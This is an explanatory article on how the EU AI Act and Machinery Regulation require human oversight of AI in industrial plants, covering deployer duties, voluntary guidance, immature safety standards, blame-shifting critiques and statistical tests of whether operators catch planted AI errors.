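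The Regulation also sets rules for supervising autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless forklifts. The supervisor must receive alerts about dangerous situations and be able to stop the machine remotely or send it to a safe position. The machine must not run while this supervisory function is inactive. Article 14 contains nothing this specific. A similar rule might suit an AI controller whose screen has failed.

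The Omnibus requires the Commission to add rules to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14 on human oversight. But the articles to be reflected don't include Article 26, which contains the deployer's duties. The manufacturer of a robot safety system that uses machine learning will therefore have to make oversight possible, but the AI Act won't require the factory to assign a competent person to do it. The factory will still have its general duties under workplace safety law.

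### The provider's duties and the plant's

Where the AI Act applies directly, the provider must do most of the compliance work. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), the provider must assess and reduce the risks of the specific product, document the product in detail, and declare that it conforms before sale, in some cases after an outside assessment.

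Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the plant must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An operator who needs a manager's approval to stop the AI lacks that authority, even if well trained.

The company running a plant can become a provider, for example by substantially modifying a high-risk system or by using a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose. If an engineer at a power station turned a chatbot into a safety monitor, the company could take on all of a provider's duties. The original provider must then disclose known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

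Companies must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, including ordinary decision aids, but under the Omnibus they don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

### Voluntary guidance and missing standards

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and agencies in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK fits plants better than Article 14 does, but it is voluntary. It recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and insists that "humans are responsible for functional safety". Much of its practical advice would make that responsibility easier to carry:

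- Train operators to check AI output against other evidence, such as a second sensor or what they can see and hear.
- Set performance thresholds below which the plant returns to its non-AI controls.
- Log the AI's actions under an identity of its own, so that investigators can tell them from a person's.
- Require vendors to disclose signs that the AI can give improper advice, and give the plant control over switching AI features off.
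- Compare the expected false alarms with how often real faults occur.

CISA and its partners warn that AI may not meet the strict safety standards used in plants, and that international AI standards mostly suit office computing.

Europe's standards are late, which is one reason for the postponed dates. Once the EU publishes a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. Data Protection Report found in May 2026 that three drafts, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, were open for public comment. Most of the others were still in preparation, and human oversight was among the subjects not yet covered.

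Standards for AI in safety functions are immature. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, recommends against using AI to correct faults at the top three of its four safety levels. ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI and functional safety, TR 5469, in 2024, but it describes methods and sets no requirements. A plant that wants to use a learned model for automatic shutdown therefore has little to certify it against. The plant can avoid this problem by using conventional logic for the shutdown function and keeping AI outside it.

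### Blame without control

Rules like Article 14 assume that people can perform the oversight they require. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are largely unable to do so, and that the policies can make flawed algorithms look acceptable. His cases come from government, but the experiments on automation bias give reason to worry about control rooms too. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, similarly complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

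Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and its makers. She compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the valve was closed, and much of the blame fell on them.

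Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it puts the duty on companies, not on the operator. It requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, and Article 26 requires those people to have training and authority. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also notes that oversight supplements the requirements for risk management, accuracy and robustness, and deals particularly with risks that remain after those requirements are applied. On this reading, a panel like the one at Three Mile Island would be the provider's failure.

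That is a fair reading of the law, but it only partly answers Elish. The Act lets providers leave some oversight measures to the plant, so a vendor could write "the operator must verify every recommendation" in the manual. If recommendations arrive every few minutes during a busy shift, nobody will do this, and after an accident the operator will appear to have broken the rules. Green would require the institution to show that oversight works before it adopts the algorithm.

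### What evidence could a regulator ask for?

Article 14 includes no test of whether oversight is effective and no threshold for passing one. A regulator that wanted to enforce the word "effectively" could ask a plant and its vendor for the following.

| Question | Useful evidence | Poor substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Do operators notice wrong output? | Share of planted errors that the plant's own operators catch on a simulator, with their usual workload | Training certificates |
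| Do they act in time? | Time from the first sign of an error to an effective response, compared with the time available | A working stop button |
| Do they reject right output? | Rejected right recommendations and unnecessary takeovers in the same trials | Overall agreement rate |
| Does stopping the AI leave the plant safe? | Handover tests in steady running and in upsets | A diagram of the fallback |
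| Can they run the plant without it? | Recent results from manual or simulator runs | Years of service |
| Do they use their authority? | Logs of takeovers with reasons, and of requests for permission to stop the AI | A written policy |

The first test needs a fair number of planted errors. Suppose a plant claims that its operators miss at most one wrong command in ten, the same rate that analysts usually assume for alarm responses. If the true rate were exactly one in ten, the chance of catching 29 errors in a row would be

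$$0.9^{29} \approx 4.7\%.$$

Twenty-nine catches without a miss would support the claim at 95% confidence. With one miss, the plant would need 46 trials. To support a claim of at most one miss in a hundred, it would need 299 catches without a miss, which few control rooms could manage. A regulator should be sceptical of any safety case that depends on such a claim.

These figures are valid only if the trials are independent and operators behave as they would on shift. People who expect planted errors look harder for them, so the plant should mix the errors into ordinary refresher training, with long stretches of correct output between them. It would also have to repeat the trials after a major change to the model or the screen, because either can affect what operators notice.
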